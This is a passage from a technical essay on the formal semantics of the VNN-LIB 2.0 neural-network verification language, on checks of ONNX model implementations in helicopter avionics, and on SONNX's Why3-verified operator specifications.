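For X = 100 the exact sum is 200, which does not fit into a signed 8-bit integer. ONNX's page for Add has no rule for this case. Two theories could be identical except for how Add handles this overflow.

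In the first, Ψ_wrap, sums wrap around, so the result is 200 − 256 = −56. Both assertions are true, so the query is satisfiable. Every input from 64 to 127, half of the non-negative inputs, is a counterexample. In the second, Ψ_sat, sums above 127 become 127. The output is then never negative for a non-negative input, so the query is unsatisfiable and the claim is proved.

The file and the query are the same in both cases, and both pass the type checker. A verifier that follows Ψ_sat will report a correct proof, but a runtime that wraps around will still return −56. VNN-LIB 2.0 doesn't prevent this mismatch, but it lets us state precisely that the verifier is sound with respect to Ψ_sat while the runtime implements Ψ_wrap.

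The definition also cannot express that ONNX permits both wrapping and saturation, because a network theory has to assign a single function to each node output. Whoever writes Ψ for an opset must choose one of the two, and must also choose a value for an out-of-range Cast, which ONNX deliberately leaves undefined. The order of additions in a float32 MatMul must be chosen too, and a theory that fixes this order describes only some of the runtimes that ONNX allows.

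The formula could accommodate this if ⟦m⟧ were instead the set of all permitted functions. A query would then be satisfiable when some permitted function and some input made every assertion true, so the int8 query would be satisfiable. An unsatisfiable query would guarantee the property on every conforming runtime, which is the second remedy from the first section. VNN-LIB 2.0 users who want this guarantee currently have to check the query separately under each theory.

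### Reading the opset from the file

The query doesn't specify which Ψ applies. Roy and colleagues intend one theory for each ONNX opset, and the verifier reads the opset number from the model file. They deliberately left the number out of the query, because a query should constrain the function a network computes and not the details of its file format. If someone exports the model again with a newer opset, the query can stay the same.

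When a query involves several files with different opsets, the verifier should currently stop with an error. An assertion that compares two networks' outputs needs a single definition of comparison, and the opsets could define it differently. But the rule makes it harder to compare an old network with its retrained successor, which is an obvious use of the new language. If the exporter has moved to a newer opset, the user must first convert one of the files, and the conversion may change the model. The standard's developers are discussing how to relax the rule for compatible opsets.

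An opset number also doesn't quite identify a theory, because ONNX can clarify an operator without changing its version number, as it did for integer division. Roy and colleagues recommend recording the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions with every verification result.

### Permission to use real numbers

Verifiers that calculate over the real numbers are not sound for queries that declare float32. Roy and colleagues did not want to exclude these verifiers from the standard, so they added the element type real. A query that uses this type must use it for every variable. By choosing it, the query's author allows the verifier to ignore the number types in the file and accepts that the result may not hold for the running network.

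Roy and colleagues give such queries a meaning by deriving a second theory, Ψ_ℝ, from any theory Ψ. The only element type in Ψ_ℝ is real, its tensors are mathematical tensors, and its comparison and arithmetic are those of the real numbers. Its models are the same files as in Ψ, but a file fits a declaration whenever the shapes match, whatever element types it contains. The definitions of typing and satisfiability apply to Ψ_ℝ unchanged.

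If the int8 query declares its variables as real, the output is 2X, which is never negative for X ≥ 0. The query is therefore unsatisfiable, as it is under Ψ_sat. The user has proved a property of doubling that fails on a wraparound runtime, but can now see from the word "real" in the query that the proof may not apply to int8 arithmetic.

Declaring a network as real fixes the arithmetic but not the meaning of the operators. The construction requires a function that assigns a real-valued meaning to each model, and someone still has to write that function. It could flip the kernel of a convolution or not, and integer Div allows even more possibilities. The first section's example divided an integer x between −7 and −1 by 2 and claimed that the result is negative. If the function treats Div as ordinary division, x = −1 gives −0.5 and the claim holds. Under ONNX's current rule, x = −1 gives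 0 and the claim fails.

### What the Agda version establishes

Roy and colleagues also wrote the complete standard in Agda, a programming language whose type checker can check proofs. Agda rejects definitions whose parts don't fit together, such as a semantics that looks up a variable without a guarantee that the variable exists and has the right type. The Agda version therefore shows that the syntax, type system and semantics are consistent with one another, and it serves as the standard's reference implementation.

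The published paper contains a mistake of the kind this can prevent. A network declaration can state that its model is equal to an earlier one or isomorphic to it, and the typing rules treat the two cases differently. The printed rule for isomorphic networks mistakenly ends in "equal-to". A human reader will easily correct this, but a program generated from the printed text would apply the wrong rule.

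The Agda version does not show that the semantics is the one users want, or that the parsers in other languages follow it. It also contains no proofs about any existing verifier, though Roy and colleagues describe it as a possible basis for such proofs.

Some useful theorems hold whatever Ψ is. For example, a query containing the assertion (or a b) is satisfiable exactly when replacing that assertion with a, or with b, gives a satisfiable query. The proof uses only the meaning of "or" and "there exists", which VNN-LIB fixes. Verifiers that can handle only lists of simple constraints depend on this theorem to split a complicated query into several simple ones. VNN-LIB's official Python package includes a function that rewrites queries into the required form.

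The package can also simplify arithmetic, but whether a simplification is correct depends on the theory. Replacing (X + 100) − 100 with X is correct over the real numbers and under Ψ_wrap, but not under Ψ_sat, where X = 100 gives 127 − 100 = 27. For that X, an assertion that the expression is at most 50 is true before the replacement and false after it. Proving such a simplifier correct requires assuming certain laws of arithmetic, so the theorem covers only theories that obey them.

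Negating a claim by hand also depends on Ψ. Version 2.0 has "and" and "or" but no "not", so to refute y ≤ 3 an author writes y > 3. These are not exact opposites in floating-point arithmetic, because every ordinary comparison with NaN ("not a number") is false. For example, a float32 model that divides x by itself, for x between 0 and 1, returns NaN at x = 0. The query y > 3 is unsatisfiable, which looks like a proof that y ≤ 3, but y ≤ 3 is false at x = 0. An author who anticipates this can add the alternative (!= Y[0] Y[0]), which is true only for NaN. Roy and colleagues leave comparison to Ψ so that it can follow floating-point rules, but anyone who negates a claim as if it were about real numbers can still get a wrong result.

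### A complete definition with a part missing

The separation seems to me the right design, because work on the query language did not have to wait for a formal semantics of ONNX, for which no group had announced a date. Developers can already agree on a grammar, check types, prove general theorems and state precisely what a verifier assumes.

But Roy and colleagues do not supply a Ψ for any opset. Until somebody does, the formula for satisfiability contains an undefined symbol whenever a query refers to an actual ONNX file. An "unsatisfiable" result then depends on how the verifier's developers interpreted the operators, as it did under version 1.0. Anyone proving a verifier correct for VNN-LIB 2.0 would first have to choose a theory.

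Writing such a theory is a large job. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) counts 193 ONNX operators. A theory does not have to cover them all, because its author can restrict it to models built from a shorter list, and many verification benchmarks need only a handful of operators. SONNX, a restricted profile of ONNX described in a later section, could supply both the list and the definitions.

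### What VNN-COMP adopted

Daggitt's announcement came with parsers and type checkers for C++, Python and Julia. In the team's tests, these tools ran between 2 and 1,000 times as fast as the parsers in some existing verifiers. Daggitt also offered developers help from a group of students with upgrading.

VNN-LIB 2.0 spread quickly. All 24 benchmarks in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, 3,373 queries in total, came in both versions 1.0 and 2.0. According to Ladner and colleagues, most tools could handle most of the new files and used version 1.0 when a file contained something they could not process. SobolBox still reads only version 1.0, and Agate used its own parser, which could not handle strict inequalities such as the one in the int8 query.

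Every benchmark in the main track also exists in version 1.0, so none of them needs the new features. The extended track is a better test of those features because four of its six benchmarks, with 200 of its 245 queries, exist only in version 2.0. Judging by their names, these four cover non-linear constraints, isomorphic networks, monotonicity and multimodal input. Monotonicity means that a larger input never gives a smaller output, so a query about it has to compare one network's outputs on two inputs. In version 2.0, the query declares the network twice and states that the second model is equal to the first. The verifier can then reuse results about one copy for the other.

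Six of the thirteen tools appear in the extended track's ranking. α,β-CROWN scored the maximum of 600 points, so no other tool beat it on any of the six benchmarks. CORA entered only the benchmarks on isomorphic networks and monotonicity, and scored 158 points. Queries about several networks are therefore already practical for at least some verifiers. The organisers plan to use only version 2.0 next year.

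This is good evidence that the grammar works, but it shows little about the semantics. A developer can read a query with the official parser, see that it declares float32, and compute over the real numbers as before. The competition still uses ONNX Runtime, a program, rather than a Ψ to settle disagreements.

In version 2.0, a conforming verifier has a command called "supports" that lists its capabilities, for example whether it accepts queries about more than one network. The solver database maintained by VNN-LIB installs each registered verifier, runs the command and stores the reply. Once theories exist, the same mechanism would be a convenient way for developers to state which one their verifier follows.

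### CAISAR and Vehicle

VNN-LIB 2.0 is still better suited to programs than to people. An assertion can refer only to single elements of a tensor, so an image with 792 pixels needs 1,584 bounds, two for each pixel. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a one-line definition of robustness became a couple of thousand lines in version 1.0, and it is not much shorter in version 2.0. Two other languages let people write the one-line definition, which a compiler then expands.

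CAISAR, from the French research institute CEA List, extends the specification language of Why3, an established platform for proving programs correct. One of Alberti and colleagues' examples states that the outputs of two networks differ by at most 0.125 for all inputs of length 5 with elements between 0 and 1. It takes nine short lines. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB could not express this property at all. In version 2.0, an author would declare both networks, assert five equalities to give them the same input, and write the negated conclusion:

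```
(assert (or (> (- B[0] D[0]) 0.125)
            (< (- B[0] D[0]) -0.125)))
```

Here B and D are the two outputs, and they must have the same element type, because version 2.0 doesn't convert between types. If one network returns float32 numbers and a compressed copy returns 8-bit integers, the assertion fails the type check unless the author declares everything as real.

CAISAR can send its specifications to nine verification tools, most of which accept only one network. It therefore automatically builds part of the specification into the network graph, which was done by hand for LinearizeNN. This saves work and avoids careless mistakes, but the verifier again checks a file that differs from the deployed one, and the user must trust the code that edits the graph.

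That code works on CAISAR's own representation of networks, which covers a subset of ONNX opset 13. Alberti and colleagues give the operators in their examples what they call an informal semantics, which describes Add for two tensors of the same shape and so leaves out broadcasting. In CAISAR's specification language, a model is an abstract function that can be applied to a vector, but the language does not define that function, which leaves the same gap as in VNN-LIB 2.0. CAISAR can also translate a network into SMT-LIB for general-purpose solvers, according to its change log. The translated query is self-contained, like the seven-line example above, but only because whoever wrote the translation has already decided what each operator means.

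Vehicle is a functional language with a stronger type system. A tensor's type includes its dimensions, so the compiler can reject a specification that applies a network to an image of the wrong size. Vehicle can also pass a verified property to Agda, where a user can prove properties of a larger system that contains the network. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Vehicle connects to far fewer verifiers than CAISAR.

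The two languages also differ in the numbers a network computes with. Cordeiro and colleagues give the same robustness property for a digit classifier in both. The Vehicle version defines the network as a function on tensors of rational numbers, while the CAISAR version uses 64-bit floating-point numbers. The verifier that receives either specification may calculate over the real numbers, and the deployed network most likely runs in 32 bits. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets the compilers of both languages specify which of these number types a query uses.

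Both languages also address a problem that no network theory can solve. Programs usually rescale an image before passing it to the network, and the ONNX file often omits this step. Suppose a program converts grey levels from 0 to 255 into numbers from −1 to 1, so that one grey level corresponds to 2/255. If someone writing a VNN-LIB query forgets the rescaling and allows each input to change by 1/255, the query covers changes of only half a grey level. Pixels have whole-number grey levels, so a proof of robustness would cover only the original image.

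## Measuring the difference: ONNX models in helicopter avionics

Until somebody writes a network theory for ONNX, nobody can prove that a deployed program computes the function its ONNX file denotes. But engineers can run the trained network and the deployed program on the same inputs and measure how much their outputs differ. Valot and colleagues developed this into a method for helicopter avionics, where a manufacturer has to convince a regulator that the program on board performs as well as the trained network.

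### What aviation guidance asks for

The draft industry standard ED-324 and a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, describe how to develop such systems. According to Valot and colleagues, both cover only systems whose failure would count as Major or Minor, the least critical classes.

Both documents divide the work into two phases. One team trains the network and checks it against requirements such as accuracy and robustness. Another team then implements it on the aircraft's hardware and checks the result. ED-324 places a "machine learning model description" between the two phases. This description specifies the trained network and omits anything that matters only for training, such as the learning rate.

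Valot and colleagues derive two objectives for this description from the guidance. It must unambiguously define every operator's function and the rules for combining operators, and the implemented program must preserve the description's semantics. If both hold, the results of the checks on the trained network also apply to the implemented program, so the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the checks on the aircraft's computer.

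The guidance doesn't prescribe a method. A manufacturer could repeat every check on the target computer. It could also reverse-engineer the training framework and reproduce its arithmetic bit for bit, but this is expensive and works for only one version of the framework. Valot and colleagues note that an earlier attempt to do this for ACAS Xu was expensive. The manufacturer may also have to redo the work, because EASA's implementation objectives apply again when it moves an approved model to new hardware or updates it with a newer version of the framework.

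### A standard that keeps slipping

EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and SAE International drafted ED-324, which SAE calls ARP6983. They formed their joint committee in 2019, according to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE opened the draft to public comment from August to mid-September in its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025).

The target publication date for ED-324 has moved several times. EUROCAE's working-group page once listed 31 December 2025, and a later version listed 30 June 2026. In April, EUROCAE's *Broadcast #24* (2026) gave the third quarter of 2026. EUROCAE seems not to have published the standard by the end of that quarter. The recent news items listed beside *NEWSblog September 2026* (Taylor, 2026), published on 30 September, include consultations on other drafts but nothing about ED-324.

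EUROCAE hopes that regulators will accept the standard as a way of complying with their rules, but EASA's rules for AI are also unfinished. As Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. As of September, it had not yet responded to the comments or published a planned second proposal on individual areas of aviation. The rulemaking builds on Issue 02 of the concept paper, according to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, so the objectives that Valot and colleagues discuss remain relevant.

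### Dividing up the permitted error

Valot and colleagues use an ONNX file as the model description, mainly because many tools can read it. The first section described the gaps they find in ONNX's operator definitions and out-of-range arithmetic. Their method avoids these gaps by comparing the trained and implemented models directly.

Let δᵢ be the trained model's error on test input i, meaning its output minus the correct answer. Let eᵢ be the implemented model's output minus the trained model's output on the same input. The implemented model's error is then δᵢ + eᵢ, and by the triangle inequality

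|δᵢ + eᵢ| ≤ |δᵢ| + |eᵢ|.

This holds for every test input, so it also holds for the largest values:

max |δᵢ + eᵢ| ≤ max |δᵢ| + max |eᵢ|.

This gives the condition from the first section, that the implementation may change each output by up to ε if the designer permits a maximum error of R and the trained model stays within R − ε. For the helicopter weight estimator described below, R is 1.0 and the trained model's largest error is 0.55, which leaves about 0.45 for the implementation. If the trained model's largest error equals R, ε is 0 and the implementation must reproduce every output exactly.

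This divides the work between two teams. The training team checks the model against the correct answers and passes on the model file with a value for ε. The implementation team needs only the trained model's outputs, not the correct answers or the requirements behind ε, so it can also test its implementation on inputs for which nobody knows the correct answer.

### Averages, squares and labels

Designers usually set limits on several measures of error, and each gives its own ε. The strictest one applies.

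The implementation changes the bias, which is the mean signed error, by the mean of the eᵢ, which lies between −ε and ε. The mean absolute error also rises by at most ε. For the weight estimator, the mean absolute error is 0.053 and the limit is 0.07, so an ε of up to 0.017 keeps it within the limit.

Squared errors are harder, because (δᵢ + eᵢ)² = δᵢ² + 2δᵢeᵢ + eᵢ² contains a product of the two errors. The mean of δᵢeᵢ is at most ε times the mean absolute error, but Valot and colleagues incorrectly use the absolute bias instead. Suppose the trained model's errors on two inputs are 1 and −1, so that the bias is 0 and the mean squared error is 1. If the implementation changes the outputs by 0.1 and −0.1, the errors become 1.1 and −1.1, and the mean squared error rises to 1.21, which exceeds the published formula's upper bound of 1.01.

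The mistake matters because the strictest limit in both experiments comes from R², a score that equals 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the correct answers. For the weight estimator, the published mean squared error of 0.005 and R² of 0.841 imply a variance of about 0.031. The required R² is 0.83, so the score can fall by 0.011 and the mean squared error can rise by about 0.011 × 0.031 = 0.00035. With the bias of 0.017, the condition is

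ε² + 2 · 0.017 · ε ≤ 0.00035,

which gives the published limit of 0.008. With the mean absolute error of 0.053 instead, ε can be only about 0.003. The same correction lowers the limit for the other network from 0.015 to about 0.003. Rounding errors are unlikely to line up with the model's own errors as they do in the example with two inputs, so R² would probably survive a difference of 0.008. But the condition is supposed to guarantee this, and at 0.008 it doesn't.

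A classifier's relevant outputs are the scores it gives to the possible labels. If no score changes by more than ε, the top label stays the same whenever it leads by more than 2ε. Valot and colleagues calculate the worst possible accuracy for a range of ε values, store the results in a table and interpolate to find the ε that matches the required accuracy.

Interpolation can overestimate ε because accuracy falls in steps, but there is also an exact rule. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly and needs only 940, so it can lose ten. We sort the 950 images by how far the correct label's score leads the next highest, then choose an ε below half of the eleventh-smallest lead. At most ten of the 950 labels can then change.

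The method also covers object detectors. It moves the corners of each predicted box by ε in whichever direction most reduces the overlap with the correct box, then recalculates the detector's precision. But both networks in the experiments predict numbers, so the rules for classifiers and detectors remain untested.

### The weight estimator and the load model

The larger of the two networks estimates a helicopter's weight during flight from 20 measurements taken at each of 16 moments. It has three bidirectional LSTM layers, which process the sequence forwards and backwards, and a final dense layer, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant. Its test set has 4,288 samples. The other network calculates the loads on the aircraft with three dense layers and ReLU functions, and its test set has 2,000 samples.

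Valot and colleagues trained both networks in Keras with 32-bit floating-point numbers and exported them to ONNX. The target computer, an NXP T1042 PowerPC processor for embedded systems, can't run ONNX Runtime, so they needed C code. For the load model they used two open-source generators, onnx2c and ACETONE, and compiled the code without optimisation. They also modified ONNX Runtime to calculate in eight number formats and ran it on an Intel server.

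The table gives the largest difference between each implementation and the trained model, with the published verdicts:

| Number format | Program and processor | Weight estimator (limit 0.008) | Load model (limit 0.015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit float | ONNX Runtime, Intel | 0.0000006, pass | not reported |
| 32-bit float | ONNX Runtime, Intel | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000003, pass |
| 32-bit float | generated C, T1042 | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000007, pass |
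| 16-bit float | ONNX Runtime, Intel | 0.003, pass | 0.002, pass |
| bfloat16 | ONNX Runtime, Intel | 0.02, fail | 0.01, fail |
| 16-bit integer | ONNX Runtime, Intel | 0.0004, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 14-bit integer | ONNX Runtime, Intel | 0.002, pass | 0.01, fail |
| 12-bit integer | ONNX Runtime, Intel | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |
| 10-bit integer | ONNX Runtime, Intel | 0.03, fail | 0.1, fail |

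The 32-bit programs on the T1042 pass easily, with differences more than 10,000 times smaller than the published limits and about 4,000 times smaller than the corrected ones. Using 64-bit arithmetic hardly reduces the differences, because the trained model calculates in 32 bits and the comparison includes the model's rounding errors.

The load model is reported as failing in two formats, but its published difference of 0.01 is below the limit of 0.015. Perhaps the unrounded differences were larger. Both formats fail anyway under the corrected limit of 0.003. Under that limit, only the verdict for the weight estimator in 16-bit floating point is in doubt, because its difference of 0.003 is too close to the limit to tell whether it passes.

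An implemented model that gets a "fail" may still be accurate enough, but this argument can't show that it is. Valot and colleagues measured the differences on the same test sets they had used for the trained models, so they had the correct answers and could have calculated R² for each implementation directly, which would have settled the doubtful cases for those samples.

The reduced formats ran only on the Intel server. The results suggest that a 16-bit version might be accurate enough for the helicopter, but nobody has shown that generated code on the T1042 would behave the same way.

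### The part done by hand

The weight estimator needed more manual work than the load model because none of the code generators that Valot and colleagues considered supports ONNX's LSTM operator. The team rebuilt the network by hand from the exported ONNX model in Ansys SCADE, a design tool for safety-critical software, which then generated the C code. To do this, they had to interpret ONNX's definition of LSTM. The tiny difference on 4,288 samples is good evidence that they interpreted it as the exporter's developers had, at least for the settings this network uses.

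The load model's file also needed changes. Valot and colleagues write that they always had to adapt an exported file to the operators and settings that a code generator accepts, partly with scripts and partly by hand. They classify all these changes as preserving the model, including its number types. But they warn that it is unclear whether a converted model is equivalent to the original without a qualified conversion tool, enough in-service experience with the tool, or a review of both models. Rebuilding a network by hand is feasible for three LSTM layers, but they consider manual work too slow and error-prone for large models.

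### Tested inputs and untested ones

Comparing the outputs at the two ends of the process catches many faults introduced in between. If an importer ignored a convolution's dilation, as ST's did, the outputs would differ on almost any input, and the comparison would reveal the fault even if nobody knew which tool had misread the file or what the file officially means.

For the same reason, a small difference doesn't show that the tools read the file correctly. Suppose that an exporter and a code generator both treat ONNX's integer Div as rounding down, although ONNX now specifies truncation. The trained and implemented models would match exactly, but a verifier that follows ONNX's rule would analyse a different function. A proof about the ONNX file would therefore need a separate bound on the difference between the verifier's function and the program on the aircraft.

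The measured difference is also weak evidence about rare inputs. In the 8-bit doubling model from the previous section, the wraparound and saturating programs give the same output for every input from 0 to 63, but their outputs differ by 255 when the input is 64. A test set of ordinary flights might never include such an input.

Random testing can support a statement about probability. Valot and colleagues suggest that the model description could include a limit on how often the difference may exceed ε, though they don't calculate one. If their 4,288 samples were independent and representative of real flights, finding no violations would give 95 percent confidence that the difference exceeds ε for fewer than about 1 in 1,400 inputs. An estimator that ran once a second could still exceed ε about every 24 minutes. If many samples come from the same flights, they aren't independent and the evidence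 is weaker. Valot and colleagues acknowledge that a test set designed to measure accuracy may not be suitable for checking an implementation, even though one of EASA's objectives limits the check to that set.

They leave a sound proof of the bound to future research. The load model looks like the easier place to start because it contains only sums, products and ReLU. The worst-case rounding bound from the section on floating-point arithmetic holds for any order of additions, so it could cover both Keras and the C code. The LSTM layers also use functions such as tanh, which different programs approximate differently, so each approximation would need its own bound.

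Such a proof would compare each program with the exact function that both approximate, so that function would have to be defined. The definition is uncontroversial for dense layers and ReLU, but for LSTM and many other operators it requires details that ONNX's definitions omit. Valot and colleagues treat this as outside the scope of their paper and refer to SONNX, the working group that is writing the missing definitions.

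## SONNX: a restricted ONNX with operators specified in Why3

Valot and colleagues expect SONNX, short for Safe ONNX, to refine the definitions of ONNX's operators. SONNX started in 2024 as a working group within the ONNX project, under the name ONNX Safety-Related Profile. A profile is a version of a standard that drops some features and tightens the rules for the rest. The group wants each operator in its profile to have one exact description for people and another for proof tools.

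*Dependable AI*, an announcement by the Portuguese software company Critical Software, lists the company, Airbus, Thales, ONERA, CEA, IRT and the University of Minho among the SONNX working group's members. The group cannot change the standard on its own. According to ONNX's *Working Groups*, such groups are temporary and submit their specifications to the project's special interest groups for approval. SONNX's definition of Conv is a careful interpretation of ONNX and will not be part of the standard unless one of those special interest groups approves it.

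SONNX had announced no release date when Roy and colleagues wrote in May 2026, and it does not seem to have released a profile by early December. Some developers are already working with its material. The programme of a 2026 DATE workshop, *Reconciling Implementation Performance and Confidence in Machine Learning*, describes the open-source deployment framework Aidge as pioneering the adoption of "the Safety ONNX standard", which presumably means SONNX's drafts.

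### Defining a case or forbidding it

Eric Jenn of the French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry presented the group's first results at the same workshop. The abstract, DATE's *SONNX*, gives the aim as meeting industrial and safety requirements "without diverging from the standard". The profile may remove functions from M, the set of all functions ONNX permits for a file, but may not add any. A runtime that conforms to the profile therefore also conforms to ONNX, though many runtimes that conform to ONNX may not conform to the profile.

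A profile can remove an ambiguity by choosing one reading. For Conv, it can state that the kernel is not reversed, which matches what deep-learning software already does and so requires no changes. It can also forbid the setting that causes the ambiguity. If a profile ruled out ceil_mode for max pooling, it would not need to define what an empty window returns, and a simple program could check compliance by reading a file's attributes.

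Some ambiguities depend on the values an operator receives, and these are harder to forbid. If a profile allowed 8-bit addition only when the sum fits into 8 bits, someone would have to prove that it does for each model and each permitted set of inputs, as with out-of-range values in Cast. Requiring sums to wrap around would avoid that proof, but it would exclude every runtime that caps them at 127.

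Restrictions also limit which networks people can use. For instance, the helicopter weight estimator in the previous section requires the LSTM operator. A formal definition must also specify which version of an operator it describes, since ONNX lists ten versions even of Constant, which only outputs a stored value.

### Words, formula and example

The best public source on the method is the repository for *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a paper for the 2026 Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV). The repository, an offshoot of SONNX, covers a subset of the operators, including Add, Sigmoid, MatMul and Conv. The wider project aims to build a complete verified system for running networks.

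Each operator has an informal specification that describes it in words, with a formula and with examples. The specification also lists the operator's inputs and attributes, with the restrictions from ONNX and those that SONNX adds. The researchers then write the formal specification from the informal one.

Three descriptions of the same function are useful because each can expose a gap in the others. Alberti and colleagues informally describe Gather, which picks values from a tensor x at the positions in y, with the formula x_{yᵢ}. This formula leaves the axis unspecified. For a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), position 1 could mean the second row, (3, 4), or the second column, (2, 4). A worked example with a matrix would show which one the writer meant.

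A stripped-down Conv shows how the method works. It has one channel, one dimension, no padding and a stride of 1. In words, the operator slides a kernel w of length K along an input x of length L, without reversing it, and leaves d positions from each kernel element to the next. The formula is

y[i] = Σ w[k] · x[i + d·k], for k from 0 to K − 1,

and the output has n = L − d·(K − 1) elements. For an example, take the input (1, 2, 4, 8), the kernel (1, −1) and d = 2. The output is (1 − 4, 2 − 8) = (−3, −6). A reader who reversed the kernel would get (3, 6), and one who ignored the dilation would get (−1, −2, −4). This one example excludes both misreadings, which none of the six examples on ONNX's own Conv page does.

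### From the definition to a program

Why3, the proof platform that CAISAR also extends, lets people write programs and state what those programs should do. It turns each statement into logical formulas, called proof obligations, that must all be true for the program to be correct, and passes them to automatic solvers.

The repository has two levels of formal specification for each operator. The abstract level defines the operator's mathematical meaning and ignores memory. For the small Conv, an author could define the sum recursively:

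S(i, 0) = 0
S(i, k + 1) = S(i, k) + w[k] · x[i + d·k]

The output y[i] is then S(i, K). At the concrete level, the author writes a program that computes the same thing with loops and arrays. In simplified notation, it could look like this:

```
for i = 0 to n - 1 do
  acc <- 0
  for k = 0 to K - 1 do
    invariant { acc = S(i, k) }
    acc <- acc + w[k] * x[i + d*k]
  done
  y[i] <- acc
done
```

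The line in braces is a loop invariant, a statement that must hold at the start of each pass of the inner loop. It creates three proof obligations. Before the first pass, acc and S(i, 0) are both 0. If acc equals S(i, k) before a pass, then adding the next product gives S(i, k + 1), by the definition of S. After the last pass, acc equals S(i, K), the required output.

The program must also never read outside the input array. The largest position it reads is (n − 1) + d·(K − 1). Since n = L − d·(K − 1), this equals L − 1, the last position in the array.

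If the programmer forgot the dilation and wrote x[i + k], the second obligation would require x[i + k] to equal x[i + d·k]. That is false in general when d is greater than 1, so no solver could prove it. The proof would therefore fail at this stage if the program contained the mistake that DatTran found in ST's importer and the definition was correct.

Such a proof uses no particular values for L, K or d, so it covers all lengths, kernels and dilations that meet the stated conditions, whereas a test covers only one choice of each. The full two-dimensional Conv follows the same pattern but needs more loops and a rule for positions in the padding. Four loops run over the images, output channels, rows and columns, and three more add up the products.

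### Tensors in a flat array

The small Conv uses only one-dimensional tensors. An image tensor has four dimensions, which a C program has to map to a single row of values in memory. The repository handles this mapping in a library that all operators share. Its module *tensor* defines tensors as mathematical objects, *libtensor* defines the C-compatible version, called ctensor, and *layout* connects the two through row-major order.

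Row-major order stores the first row, then the second, and so on. An element with indices (i₀, i₁, i₂) in a tensor of shape (d₀, d₁, d₂) goes to the position

(i₀·d₁ + i₁)·d₂ + i₂.

In a tensor of shape (2, 3, 4), the element (1, 2, 3) goes to position (1·3 + 2)·4 + 3 = 23, the last of the 24 positions from 0 to 23.

Proofs about operators need two facts about this formula, that valid indices never lead outside the array and that different elements never share a position. For the first, suppose the leading dimensions hold N elements and their indices give a position p of at most N − 1. Adding a dimension of length d and an index i of at most d − 1 gives the position p·d + i, which is at most (N − 1)·d + d − 1 = N·d − 1. The second holds because dividing p·d + i by d gives quotient p and remainder i, and repeating this on p recovers the other indices.

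With this layout, an author can state what it means for the C-compatible program to be correct. Let α(t) be the mathematical tensor that a stored tensor t represents, so that each element of α(t) is the value at the corresponding position in memory. For Conv, the theorem is

α(conv_C(x, w)) = conv(α(x), α(w)).

On the left, the program runs on the stored tensors and α translates the result. On the right, α translates the inputs and the abstract definition is applied to them. The repository's term for this is a refinement proof. Since the abstract Conv permits only one output for each input, the program's translated result must equal that output.

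Machine integers can also overflow. A tensor of shape (64, 512, 256, 256) has 2³¹ elements, one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer. Every position fits in such an integer, but the element count does not, so a program that stores the count in one could fail on a valid shape. To be proved correct, the program must either use larger integers or have a precondition that excludes such shapes.

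### Real numbers or floating point

The refinement theorem compares two results for equality, so both levels must use the same kind of number. If the definition used real numbers and the program used 32-bit floating-point numbers, the theorem would be false. For example, the loop above adds from left to right, so it would return 0 for the earlier sum 16777216 + 1 − 16777216, whose exact value is 1.

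The repository's module *std* creates a datatype for floating-point numbers. The meaning of a proof then depends on the laws its author assumes for this type. If the author assumes that floating-point addition behaves like real addition, a solver may add terms in any order, and it could verify a program that returns 0 where the definition gives 1.

A more careful author assumes no laws of arithmetic, so the solver can use only the fact that adding the same two numbers always gives the same result. The Conv proof above still works, because the loop performs the same additions as S in the same order. Such a theorem holds for any arithmetic, including floating point. It would specify the operator at Valot and colleagues' level SL2, except for functions that need approximation.

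If the definition fixes the order of additions, a GPU library that adds in pairs does not refine it, so the profile would have to ban such libraries or allow a tolerance. Some details that make no difference over the real numbers also matter in floating-point arithmetic. For example, a program can multiply padding zeros by the weights or skip them, and both give the same sum unless a weight is infinite. In that case, the program that multiplies computes 0 × ∞, which is NaN, and the program that skips the zeros does not.

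Neither the repository's documentation nor Critical Software claims a bound on how far the program's results can be from the exact real-number results. A verifier's proof over the real numbers therefore needs a separate rounding bound before it applies to this code, as it would for ONNX Runtime.

### Solvers, drivers and the C compiler

Anyone can rerun the proofs in the repository. The default solver is Alt-Ergo, but users can choose Z3 or CVC5. The documentation shows how to open the stored proof for Add, whose goals are marked as proved.

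Rerunning the proofs can take some effort. According to the documentation, the versions of Why3 and the solvers matter, some goals need more time than the default, and some rely on steps a person applied by hand, which the repository stores in a file for each operator. If a goal fails with a newer solver, the operator may still be correct, but someone has to repair the proof. This work grows with the number of operators and versions in the profile.

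A user also has to trust the solvers and the driver files that connect them to Why3. According to Why3's *Technical Informations*, these files describe how Why3 interacts with each external prover, and users can add entries for their own theories. A wrong entry could let a solver prove a false statement.

Why3 then extracts C code from the concrete program, using another set of drivers that map Why3's types and functions to C code. An error in these drivers could make the C code behave differently from the program that was proved correct. For example, Why3's library has one integer division that rounds −7/2 to −4 and another that truncates it to −3, and C's `/` operator truncates. If a driver translated the first division to `/`, the C code would compute −3 where the proved program computes −4.

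After extraction, the repository's scripts compile the code with gcc, but only to check that it is valid C. No proof covers the compiler. On processors with a fused multiply-add instruction, gcc may by default use it in the Conv loop, and the floating-point result can then differ from the definition in the last digits. A compiler option turns this off.

*Formal Safety Verification of ONNX Operators*, a student project by Sá, Liquito and Caixeiro at the University of Minho, checks C code generated from Why3. The students added specifications to the code and verified it with Frama-C, a separate verification tool for C, which can catch errors in the translation to C that Why3 misses. They report complete proofs of memory safety and correct results for MatMul, Where and Clip, which limits values to a range.

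The students also proved all 325 obligations for a chain of operators that forms LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits. Each operator in the chain is a stub, with a specification but no code. The proof shows that tensor shapes match from layer to layer and that the 27 intermediate buffers never overlap in memory. The students left the arithmetic of convolution, as well as rounding, to future work. A convolution that always returned zeros could therefore fit into the proved chain, so the proof is not evidence that a real LeNet-5 program recognises digits.

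### A property on top of the operators

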